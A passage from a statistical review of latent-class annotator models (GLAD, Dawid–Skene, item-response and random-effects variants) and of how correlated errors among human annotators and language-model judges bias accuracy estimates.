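Each vote therefore has weight $\alpha_j\beta_i$. Since $\beta_i$ multiplies the whole sum, it can't change which side wins the weighted vote. If the two classes are equally common, an item's difficulty affects only the model's confidence in the label. Suppose an annotator of ability 2 says yes and two others, of abilities 1 and 0.5, say no. The sum is 0.5 in favour of yes, which gives a probability of 82% if $\beta_i = 3$ and 56% if $\beta_i = 0.5$. When one class is rarer, difficulty can also change the label, because on a hard item the model gives the votes less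 weight and relies more on the prevalence.

Difficulty has a less direct effect through the abilities, which the M step re-estimates. No closed formula exists here, unlike in Dawid–Skene, so the algorithm climbs the expected log-likelihood $Q$ by gradient ascent. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets*, a talk about an earlier version of the model, give the derivatives:

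$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \alpha_j} = \sum_i \big(p_{ij} - \sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)\big)\,\beta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \beta_i} = \sum_j \big(p_{ij} - \sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)\big)\,\alpha_j.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability, from the latest E step, that annotator $j$ labelled item $i$ correctly, and $\sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)$ is the accuracy that the current parameters predict. An annotator's estimated ability rises if they do better than predicted, with easy items counting for more because of the factor $\beta_i$. An item's estimated difficulty rises if annotators do worse on it than predicted.

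For example, if three annotators have ability 1 and every item has $\beta_i = 2.72$, the model predicts 94% accuracy. If the annotators agree on an item, the E step makes each of them more than 99.9% likely to be right, and the gradient for $\beta_i$ is about +0.18. If they split two to one, the two in the majority are right with probability 0.94, as predicted, but the dissenter is right with probability only 0.06, so the gradient is −0.88 and the item becomes harder.

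Without priors, the estimates of $\beta_i$ go to extremes. The likelihood for a unanimous item keeps rising as $\beta_i$ goes to infinity, and the likelihood for a two-to-one split among equally able annotators is highest at $\beta_i = 0$. Whitehill and colleagues used a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for each ability, and the same prior for the logarithm of each $\beta_i$. With these priors and three annotators whose abilities stay at 1, the only possible estimates are $\beta_i \approx 3.6$ for a unanimous item and about 1.3 for a split one. These correspond to error rates of about 3% and 21%.

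The priors also fix the scale, since doubling every ability and halving every $\beta_i$ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Under the prior on ability, about 16% of annotators are worse than chance. If experts have already labeled some items, the algorithm can use those gold labels by setting the prior probability of the known class close to 1. Whitehill and colleagues fitted the model to a database of a million images in about ten minutes on one processor core.

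### GLAD's experiments

Whitehill and colleagues' first simulation used 2,000 images and between 4 and 20 annotators. GLAD recovered more true labels than majority voting, especially with few annotators, and its estimates of ability and difficulty improved with more annotators. The simulation generated its data from GLAD itself, drawing abilities and difficulties from the distributions that the fitting procedure used as priors. It therefore tests the algorithm but not whether real annotators behave like the model.

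They then compared GLAD with Dawid–Skene as well as majority voting. Fifty simulated annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard, with these probabilities of a correct label:

| Annotator | Hard image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.54 | 1 |

Averaged over 20 runs, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25:1, which is probably backwards. With 48 good annotators and two bad ones, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. With two good and 48 bad, it would be wrong on about 10% of the images, and with one good and 49 bad, on about 12%, which fits the reported error of 11.2%. The talk describes a similar simulation with 30 annotators, a ratio of 10:1 and a majority-vote error of 9%. Reversing that ratio also gives an error of about 9%.

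Under the reversed ratio, Dawid–Skene gives bad annotators too much weight. It estimates a single accuracy for each annotator, averaged over easy and hard images. This accuracy is 0.975 for good annotators and 0.77 for bad ones, so a good annotator's vote has about three times the weight of a bad one's. But all the errors occur on hard images, where the accuracies are 0.95 and 0.54 and the correct ratio of weights is about 18 to 1. As a result, the bad annotators, who are nearly guessing on hard images, outvote the two good ones too often. GLAD can learn that labels on easy images provide little evidence about which annotators are good.

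GLAD also fits the table very well. Setting $\alpha = 1$ for bad annotators, $\alpha = 18.4$ for good ones and $\beta = 0.16$ for hard images reproduces the hard column, and letting $\beta$ go to infinity reproduces the easy one. As GLAD assumes, difficulty lowers the bad annotators' accuracy towards 50% but never below it. The simulation shows that a model without difficulty can lose a lot of accuracy when the data fit GLAD's assumptions.

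Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD with real people by posting 100 small pictures of Greebles on Mechanical Turk, where ten people labelled each one. Greebles are computer-generated figures that look a little like faces, and their "gender" depends on whether their horns point up or down. The true answers were certain because a program had drawn the figures. GLAD beat majority voting at every number of labels per image from 2 to 8 ($p < 0.01$). The 100 trials at each number drew repeatedly on the same thousand labels, so the significance test gives little evidence about how GLAD would do on other images or with other workers.

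In the harder test, 20 workers judged whether photographs showed Duchenne smiles. These smiles, which people associate with real enjoyment, involve a muscle around the eyes that stays relaxed in a social smile. The workers supplied 3,572 labels for 160 images, and two certified experts in coding facial expressions provided the gold labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the images, compared with 71.9% for majority voting.

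That gap is ten images, 125 against 115. Calling every smile social would have matched the experts on 102. The dataset has 3,572 labels, but 20 workers labelling each of the 160 images once would produce at most 3,200, so at least 372 must be repeats by the same person on the same image. GLAD treats these repeats as independent evidence, as Dawid and Skene did with their anaesthetist who graded every form three times.

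Neither test with real annotators included Dawid–Skene, so GLAD's advantage over majority voting could come from its estimates of ability alone. The results therefore don't show that modelling difficulty helped. Whitehill and colleagues also added up to 5,000 random labels and up to 750 deliberately reversed ones to the smile data. GLAD's accuracy fell much less than majority voting's, but this again tests how well it handles bad annotators.

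### The correlation GLAD implies

Once the true label and the difficulty are both fixed, GLAD's annotators err independently. For two annotators on item $i$,

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong} \mid z_i, \beta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha_1\beta_i}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha_2\beta_i}}.$$

If the difficulty is unknown, the probability that both annotators err is the product of their error probabilities on each item, averaged over items. This average includes the variance term from Eckhardt and Lee's theorem.

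Suppose both annotators have ability 1, and half of the items have $\beta = 3$ and half have $\beta = 0.5$. Their error rates are 0.047 on the easy items and 0.378 on the hard ones, or 0.212 overall. They both err on 0.2% of the easy items and 14.3% of the hard ones, or about 7.2% of all items, compared with 4.5% if their errors were independent. The variance of the error rate across items is 0.027, and dividing it by $0.212 \times 0.788$ gives the correlation between their errors, $\varphi \approx 0.16$. If one annotator is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong rises from 21% to 34%.

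The size of the correlation depends on ability and the mix of items. The table uses the same items with pairs of equally able annotators.

| Ability of both | Error, easy items | Error, hard items | $\varphi$ | Joint errors relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.438 | 0.08 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.378 | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.269 | 0.15 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.119 | 0.06 | 2.0 times |

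Weak annotators make errors across almost all items, so difficulty affects them less. The best annotators err only on hard items, and rarely even on those, so $\varphi$ stays small even though they err together twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

GLAD also limits error correlation, because annotators with positive ability never have an error rate above one half on any item. Two equally able annotators with positive ability and mean error rate $\mu$ therefore can't have an error correlation above $(0.5 - \mu)/(1 - \mu)$, which is 0.47 if they err on 5% of items and 0.44 if they err on 10%. Any two annotators with positive ability have positively correlated errors whenever difficulty varies, because they find the same items hard. The correlation is negative only if one of them has negative ability. With abilities of 1 and −1 and the same items as before, $\varphi$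 is −0.16, because the adversarial annotator is right most often on the hard items.

### Subtracting difficulty instead

Han and colleagues build their model directly on the exam equations, with an unknown true label. Han and colleagues give each annotator one ability for truly positive items and another for truly negative items, which preserves the sensitivity and specificity of Dawid–Skene. Each item has a difficulty $d_i$, a discrimination $\delta_i$ and a guessing probability $\lambda_i$:

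$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \lambda_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_j - d_i)}},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability that matches the item's true class. Fixing some of these parameters produces simpler models. With no guessing, equal discrimination and equal difficulty, what remains is Dawid–Skene. With one ability per annotator, no guessing and equal difficulty, the log-odds of a correct label are $\delta_i\alpha_j$, which is GLAD's formula. In exam terms, then, GLAD's "difficulty" is really low discrimination, and every item has difficulty 0.

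The two forms make different predictions about hard items. For example, an expert might have log-odds of 3 on an ordinary item and a novice might have log-odds of 1.

| Item | GLAD: expert | GLAD: novice | Subtraction: expert | Subtraction: novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Hard ($\beta$ halved, or $d = 2$) | 82% | 62% | 73% | 27% |
| Very hard ($\beta$ cut to a tenth, or $d = 4$) | 57% | 52% | 27% | 5% |

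As an item gets harder, GLAD predicts that annotators will approach guessing, whereas item-response models that subtract difficulty from ability predict that their accuracy will fall towards zero, dropping below chance first for the least able. A prompt in unfamiliar slang might be hard in GLAD's sense, since annotators who don't understand it can only guess. A harmful request that reads like a routine chemistry question is hard in the item-response sense, because most people will confidently call it harmless. GLAD can't represent this kind of item unless most annotators have negative ability.

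The guessing probability $\lambda_i$ sets a floor on accuracy. With $\lambda_i = 0.5$, annotators are 50% accurate on even the hardest item, as in GLAD. Han and colleagues also require every annotator's sensitivity and specificity on an item of average difficulty to add up to more than 1. This rules out adversarial annotators, but items can still be misleading. For example, an annotator with abilities of 1 on both classes has an accuracy of only 27% when $d_i = 2$.

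Subtracting difficulty from ability also changes the relative weights of votes. If each annotator has one ability and there is no guessing, a vote has weight $\delta_i(\alpha_j - d_i)$, so harder items give experts relatively more influence. Suppose an expert of ability 3 disagrees with three novices of ability 1. At difficulty 0 they tie. At difficulty 0.5 the expert wins by 2.5 to 1.5, and at difficulty −1 the novices win by 6 to 4. Under GLAD, difficulty scales every annotator's weight by the same factor, so this vote is a tie at any difficulty.

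### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists ask members of a culture yes/no questions, such as whether an illness is contagious, without knowing which answers the culture regards as correct. Batchelder and Romney (1988) model this with three assumptions: each question has one correct answer for everybody, responses are independent given the correct answers, and each respondent's two error rates are the same on every question. They show that this is a two-class latent class model, so it is equivalent to Dawid–Skene for yes/no labels.

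Their version gives each annotator $j$ a competence $D_j$ and a guessing bias $g_j$. The annotator knows the answer with probability $D_j$, and otherwise says yes with probability $g_j$. Sensitivity is therefore $D_j + (1 - D_j)g_j$ and the false-alarm rate is $(1 - D_j)g_j$.

Batchelder and Romney tested the model's fit on 41 students' answers to 40 true/false general knowledge questions, analysed in ten groups of four students. The misfit statistic for all ten groups together was 64.9 on 63 degrees of freedom, about what chance would produce if the model were true. But each group's answers to the 40 questions were spread over 16 possible patterns, so the test could have detected only a strong dependence between students.

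They doubted that questions are equally difficult, however, and their paper ends with a proposal for relaxing the assumption. It applies the Rasch model to the probability of *knowing* the answer. Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder, in *Bayesian Cultural Consensus Theory*, write it with an ability $a_j$ and a difficulty $q_i$ that both lie between 0 and 1:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{a_j(1 - q_i)}{a_j(1 - q_i) + q_i(1 - a_j)}.$$

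If $q_i = 0.5$, competence equals ability, so an annotator with $a_j = 0.8$ knows the answer 80% of the time. The same annotator knows the answer only 31% of the time if $q_i = 0.9$.

In this model, annotators who don't know the answer guess according to their own bias, so their labels on hard items need not be 50/50 guesses. If the annotator with ability 0.8 says "harmful" in only 10% of guesses, their error rate on a hard prompt ($q_i = 0.9$) is 62% when the prompt is harmful and 7% when it is harmless. If most annotators share this bias, most of them will miss the hard harmful prompts. With no bias ($g_j = 0.5$), accuracy can't fall below 50%, as in GLAD.

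A model with no answer key included item difficulty in 1988, three years after Eckhardt and Lee's report and 21 years before GLAD. GLAD brought item difficulty to crowdsourcing, and Whitehill and colleagues claim priority only for a method that is also "unsupervised and efficient". Their claim is reasonable because the first general method for estimating the consensus model with item difficulty, which Karabatsos and Batchelder published in 2003, relied on slow random sampling. Oravecz and colleagues report that no ethnographic study had used that method before they wrote their own software. Oravecz, Anders and Batchelder later added covariates, which are measured facts about respondents and questions that help predict the parameters. *Maximum Likelihood Item Easiness Models for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* extends the theory to continuous ratings and tries both multiplicative and additive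 forms of item easiness.

### Random effects for diagnostic tests

Medical statisticians took a different route. Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic-Tests*, start from the observation that tests on the same patients are often dependent even when one knows who is ill, and that latent class models then usually fit badly. They give each patient an unobserved number $t_i$ that affects all the tests. Beath (2017), in *randomLCA*, a guide to software for fitting such models, sets out the equation. For a patient in true class $c$,

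$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1 \mid c, t_i) = \Phi(a_{cj} + b_j t_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a_{cj}$ sets how often test $j$ comes out positive for a typical member of the class, and $b_j$ is how strongly the test responds to $t_i$. The model assumes that $t_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Here $t_i$ changes the probability of a *yes*, whether or not *yes* is correct. A high value makes an ill patient easy to diagnose and a healthy one hard. In GLAD, by contrast, an item's $\beta_i$ changes accuracy in the same direction whatever the true label.

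The model also averages over the normal distribution of $t_i$ instead of estimating a difficulty for each item, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of patients. With equal loadings ($b_j = b$ for every test), it has only one more parameter than Dawid–Skene. That still raises the minimum number of tests from three to four, because three are only just enough for Dawid–Skene.

| Model | What a harder item does | Accuracy on the hardest items, for a competent annotator | Separate error rates for the two classes? | Difficulty estimated per item? |
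|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | No difficulty | Same as on other items | Yes | No |
| GLAD | Shrinks the log-odds of a correct label towards 0 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Ability minus difficulty, no guessing | Lowers the log-odds of a correct label | 0% | In Han and colleagues' version | Yes |
| Cultural consensus with difficulty | Lowers the chance of knowing the answer | $g_j$ if the true label is yes, $1 - g_j$ if no | Through the guessing bias | Yes |
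| Random effects | Shifts the chance of a yes up or down | 0% | Yes | No, assumes a normal distribution |

Beath fits the random-effects model to one of the data sets that Qu and colleagues analysed, in which five dentists each judged 3,869 dental X-rays for caries (tooth decay). On 100 X-rays, all five reported caries. A two-class model with conditional independence predicts 58, while the version with a shared random effect and equal loadings predicts 102. With the estimated loading of 0.70, the dentist most likely to report caries does so on 30% of typical X-rays of sound teeth, but on 80% of those whose $t_i$ is at the 97.5th percentile. For two dentists who each miss half of the decayed teeth, this loading implies an error correlation of about 0.22 on those teeth.

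Beath also compares models by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, with lower scores being better. The independent two-class model scores 15,021.6, and the random-effects version with equal loadings scores 14,944.7. A model with only one class and a separate loading for each dentist has the best score, 14,938.3. It has the same form as the two-parameter exam model. In this model, decay varies in severity along a single scale and each dentist has a different threshold for reporting it, so there is no true yes/no label to recover. Qu and colleagues kept two classes because they assumed from the start that a tooth either has caries or doesn't.

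## What goes wrong when a model ignores shared difficulty?

The Dawid–Skene model has no answer key, so it estimates annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. This works if they err independently, because independent annotators rarely agree on a wrong answer. If some items are hard for everyone, annotators agree on wrong answers more often than the model predicts. The model then underestimates their error rates and gives their agreement too much weight. The second problem would remain even with the correct error rates.

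### Error rates that come out too low

In the earlier example, annotators mislabel easy prompts with probability 0.01 and the hardest tenth with probability 0.41, so each annotator errs on 5% of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, harmful and harmless prompts have the same mix of easy and hard, and three annotators label each prompt. An analyst fits the simplest Dawid–Skene model, with a single error rate $e$ and the prevalence fixed at one half.

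Under this model, the annotators split two to one when exactly one or exactly two of them err:

$$\Pr(\text{split}) = 3e(1-e)^2 + 3e^2(1-e) = 3e(1-e).$$

All other votes are unanimous. Because the two classes are symmetric, the maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the share of prompts with a split vote, and the best $e$ makes the model's share equal the real one. The real share is

$$E[3\theta(1-\theta)] = 0.9 \times 3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 3 \times 0.41 \times 0.59 = 0.0993.$$

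Setting $3e(1-e) = 0.0993$ gives $e(1-e) = 0.0331$, and therefore

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4 \times 0.0331}}{2} \approx 0.034.$$

The model estimates an error rate of 3.4% when the truth is 5%. The size of the gap follows from Eckhardt and Lee's variance term. Since $E[\theta(1-\theta)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ and $\varphi = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/(\mu(1-\mu))$,

$$e(1-e) = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\varphi).$$

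When errors are rare, the model therefore misses roughly a fraction $\varphi$ of them (30% here). It can detect errors only when annotators disagree, and annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Labelling more prompts would not expose the problem, because the fitted model reproduces the frequency of all eight vote patterns exactly. Estimating the prevalence and giving each annotator a separate sensitivity and specificity would not help either, because with three annotators that larger model has only one solution, apart from swapping the class names, and it gives the same 3.4%.

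More annotators per prompt would help in this example. Only 41% of annotators mislabel the hard prompts, so the majority in a large panel is almost always right, errors appear as disagreement with the majority, and the estimate rises towards 5%. If more than half of the annotators mislabeled the hard prompts, the estimate would stay too low however large the panel.

### Agreement that counts for too much

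Suppose the annotators label 10,000 of these prompts. The table gives the number of wrong majority labels and the numbers expected under two versions of the independent model, one with the correct error rate of 5% and one with the fitted rate of 3.4%.

| | Wrong labels among 9,007 unanimous prompts | Wrong labels among 993 split prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 69 | 300 |
| Independence, correct error rate | 1.3 | 50 |
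| Independence, fitted error rate | 0.4 | 34 |

For unanimous prompts, the fitted model's probability of a wrong label is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + (1-e)^3} \approx 0.0045\%,$$

and the true probability is $E[\theta^3]/0.9007 = 0.0069/0.9007$, or about 0.77%. The model is too confident by a factor of about 170. Most of this comes from assuming independence, since the correct error rate still gives a figure about 50 times too low. The underestimated error rate multiplies the mistake by a further 3.3.

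With both classes equally common, one annotator's label is right with odds of 19 to 1. A model that ignores shared difficulty is overconfident because it treats errors as independent and multiplies the odds by 19 for each further matching label, giving 361 to 1 after two labels and 6,859 to 1 after three. The true odds are only 54 to 1 after two and 130 to 1 after three, because most wrong labels come from hard prompts, where the next annotator is often wrong too.

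Split votes are even more misleading. About 73% of them occur on hard prompts, and the majority is wrong in 30% of all split votes, but the fitted model estimates this error rate at 3.4%. If a company sent prompts to experts whenever the model was less than 95% sure, it would send none, and all 369 wrong labels would stay in the data.

### What medical statisticians found

Medical tests have the same problem. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of a stool examination, which is more likely to reveal a parasite in a severely ill patient. If severity also affects a second test, the two tests will tend to miss the same mildly ill patients.

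They credit Vacek (1985) with a simple way of writing this down. For two tests with sensitivities $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$\Pr(\text{both positive} \mid \text{ill}) = S_1 S_2 + c,$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the results among ill patients. The probability that both tests are negative also rises by $c$, and the probability of each kind of disagreement falls by $c$. Healthy patients have a separate covariance.

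Vacek worked out the consequences for two tests given to two populations. That design has six independent frequencies, so an analyst who assumes independence can solve for all six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences). According to Torrance's *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), Vacek showed that dependence can make the estimated error rates too low and bias the prevalence estimates in either direction.

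Torrance extended this with simulations of three and four observers in one population. Observers with correlated errors looked more accurate than they were, while any independent observer in the same group looked less accurate.

A small example shows why. Three annotators each err on 10% of prompts, and half of the prompts are harmful. Annotators 1 and 2 have an error correlation of 0.30, so they are both wrong on 3.7% of prompts instead of 1%, and they disagree on 12.6%. Each of them disagrees with annotator 3, whose errors are independent, on 18%. If $d_{ij}$ is the rate at which annotators $i$ and $j$ disagree, the independent model implies that $1 - 2d_{ij} = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$, and so

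$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{13})}{1-2d_{23}} = \frac{0.748 \times 0.64}{0.64} = 0.748.$$

This gives estimated error rates of 6.8% for annotators 1 and 2 and 13% for annotator 3. The model wrongly ranks annotator 3, the most independent, as the least accurate. When annotators 1 and 2 outvote annotator 3, the model assigns their label a probability of 97%, but that label is correct only 72% of the time.

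Torrance also found that the model usually overestimates prevalence when the true value is below 50%. This error was most dangerous when the condition was rare and the false-alarm rate was high, which is common in screening. Suppose 20 prompts in 1,000 are harmful and two annotators both wrongly flag another 20. The model has little information to separate the two groups, so it may count many of the false alarms as harmful.

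Medical statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the bias is generally small, even when a patient characteristic has a moderate effect on both tests. The covariance is largest when the characteristic has only two values and a very strong effect on both tests, and the easy and hard prompts come close to this extreme. If the error rates were instead 4% on easy prompts and 14% on hard ones, the average would still be 5%, but $\varphi$ would be only 0.02. The fitted error rate would then be 4.9%, so a study of error rates could safely ignore this much dependence. A company relying on unanimous votes could not, because unanimous labels would still be wrong 2.8 times as often as the model predicts.

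Errors are not always correlated. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* warns that a general positive correlation would make latent class analysis overestimate both sensitivity and specificity, but its comparison of laboratory methods found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence gave biased accuracy estimates and unreliable intervals, but still did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

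### Asking one language model ten times

A cheap way to collect several labels is to ask the same language model repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. Analysts often count how many of the $N$ answers are "yes" and fit a mixture of two binomial distributions, which is Dawid–Skene with a single shared annotator. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, replace each binomial with a beta-binomial. If $k$ is the number of yes answers, $\pi$ the prevalence, $\varepsilon_0$ the false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon_1$ the miss rate, then

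$$\Pr(k) = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\big(k;\, N,\, \varepsilon_0 s,\, (1-\varepsilon_0)s\big) + \pi\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\big(k;\, N,\, (1-\varepsilon_1)s,\, \varepsilon_1 s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The model draws each item's probability of a yes from a beta distribution whose mean is $\varepsilon_0$ if the true label is no and $1-\varepsilon_1$ if it is yes. The $N$ answers are independent draws with that probability. The model sets the variance of the beta distribution to $m(1-m)\rho$, where $m$ is its mean, so $\rho$ equals $\varphi$ within one true class. At $\rho = 0$ the model reduces to the ordinary binomial mixture. As $\rho$ approaches 1, all the answers for an item become identical.

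This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument with difficulty assumed to follow a beta distribution. Nicola and Goyal had also made that assumption in their 1990 beta-binomial model of correlated failures in multiversion software, which Zhang and Martinez do not cite. The beta distribution does reasonably well on the prompt example, even though the real difficulty function takes only two values. With mean 0.05 and $\rho = 0.30$, it implies that a unanimous label from three annotators is wrong 0.92% of the time, compared with a true rate of 0.77%. The analyst would need to know $\rho$ already, because three ratings per item are too few to estimate it.

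The correlation also determines how much the extra ratings are worth. The variance of an average of $N$ ratings contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so it exceeds the independent value by a factor known in survey statistics as the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (N-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\mathrm{DE}}.$$

The effective number of ratings, $N_{\text{eff}}$, cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, any number of ratings is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

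Zhang and Martinez measured $\rho$ for seven open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and human labels served as the ground truth. They used 150 items from VerifyBench, where half of the answers were correct, and 100 from a harder split, where 24% were correct. Every model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments across 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two splits). One prompt also asked for a difficulty rating, and another withheld the reference answer.

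On the balanced split, $\rho$ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez computed these figures separately for correct and incorrect answers, since otherwise a perfectly accurate model would have seemed highly correlated just because it always gives the right label. Larger models were not noticeably less correlated than smaller ones.

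The binomial model's nominal 95% interval for the false-alarm rate missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, by a median of 0.31. The cause is the same as in the three-annotator example. Most items received ten yeses or ten noes, and the binomial model fits such consistency by pushing its estimates of both error rates towards zero.

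The beta-binomial model did much better on the balanced split, where its intervals for the prevalence and the false-alarm rate each contained the human-label value about 90% of the time. Some of this success comes from the width of the false-alarm intervals, which were about twelve times as wide and averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder split, they contained the true false-alarm rate only 57% of the time. Most of those failures came from seven settings without a reference answer, where the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Neither model can represent such a judge without gold labels.

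In their simulations, where the true sum of the error rates was 0.25, the correction weakened as the correlation grew. These are the average estimates with ten ratings per item:

| $\rho$ | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 0.25 | 0.229 | 0.254 |
| 0.50 | 0.163 | 0.234 |
| 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.063 |

With the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven real models had $\rho$ above 0.7 on the balanced split, a range in which the beta-binomial model still misses a large part of the error. The simulations used maximum likelihood and the benchmark study used Bayesian estimates, so the two may behave differently. Modelling the correlation also improved the labels only slightly. At $\rho = 0.5$, the beta-binomial model classified 89.7% of simulated items correctly, compared with 88.5% for a majority vote. At $\rho = 0.9$, every method did about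 as well as asking once.

The models' own difficulty ratings explained little of the correlation. The ratings correlated only weakly with the models' actual errors (0.18 to 0.31), and adjusting for them removed 0% to 35% of the excess variance. The models rated almost everything as easy.

All ten ratings of an item came from the same model, so $\rho$ measures how consistently a model repeats its own answers. It doesn't show whether different annotators find the same items hard. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have $\rho = 1$ even if no other annotator made the same mistakes.

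### Nine different judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three data sets, the models judged how two pieces of text relate, for example whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of these items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the gold label. On a fourth data set, RewardBench, the models judged which of two chatbot responses was better. Kohli used 1,000 items from each data set.

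Kohli computed the correlation $\varphi$ between the errors of every pair of models, then put the average into the design-effect formula to get an effective number of votes. The last four columns give the percentage of correct labels.

| Data set | Mean $\varphi$ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
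| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene was no better than a majority vote overall. It got 13 more items wrong on MNLI and 8 more right on AlphaNLI, and it was nearly identical on the other two. Even weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires gold labels, gained at most 0.2 points. The best single model clearly beat the panel on three of the four data sets, though identifying that model also requires gold labels.

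On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They voted unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with an expected 0.02%. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since pairs from the same family had only slightly higher correlations than pairs from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

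Kohli suggests that Dawid–Skene did worse on MNLI because it misestimates error rates when judges are highly correlated. As in the example with annotators 1, 2 and 3, a cluster of models that share mistakes could get too much weight and a more independent model too little. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is highly correlated with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's majority-vote accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

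Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Two-thirds of the items came from the parts of each language data set where people disagreed most. On the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Doubtful gold labels raise the measured correlation because models that give the same reasonable alternative answer are all marked wrong. But they can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

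The effective number of votes is also a poor guide when errors are rare, because it describes the variance of an average. Three of Knight and Leveson's missile programs would count as 2.9 independent versions, even though a vote of three failed far more often than independence predicts. Similarly, a panel of accurate annotators could have an effective number of votes close to its actual size while its unanimous labels were wrong far more often than a Dawid–Skene model would estimate.

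Kohli measures item difficulty by how much people disagree about an item, and attributes to it only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's real and predicted accuracy on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. But an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such an item has a high $\theta(x)$ for the pool of models. A difficulty score estimated from the models' own labels might therefore explain much more of the gap.

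## Can difficulty and correlated error be estimated from the labels alone?

Collecting more prompts reduces random error, but even unlimited prompts can't settle some questions, because different answers to them predict exactly the same labels. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. The Dawid–Skene model is identifiable if annotators err independently. A harder question is whether we can detect and measure correlation between their errors from the labels alone.

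### Counting what the labels can determine

Walter and Irwig count seven free frequencies in the labels from three yes/no annotators, which equals the number of parameters in the two-class Dawid–Skene model. The model can therefore fit almost any set of labels perfectly, whether or not the annotators err independently. Only an impossible estimate, such as a negative error rate, would reveal a problem.

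*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for the three-test case from the two-way and three-way associations between results, and warns that these formulas "have no basis" when conditional independence fails. The covariance between two annotators' labels shows why. Let $G_j$ be annotator $j$'s rate of saying yes to harmful prompts minus their rate of saying yes to harmless ones. Then

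$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1, y_2) = \pi(1-\pi)\,G_1G_2 + \pi\,c_{+} + (1-\pi)\,c_{-},$$

where $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ are the covariances between their errors on harmful and on harmless prompts. An analyst sees only the left-hand side. Dawid–Skene sets $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ to zero, so it explains the whole covariance by accuracy.

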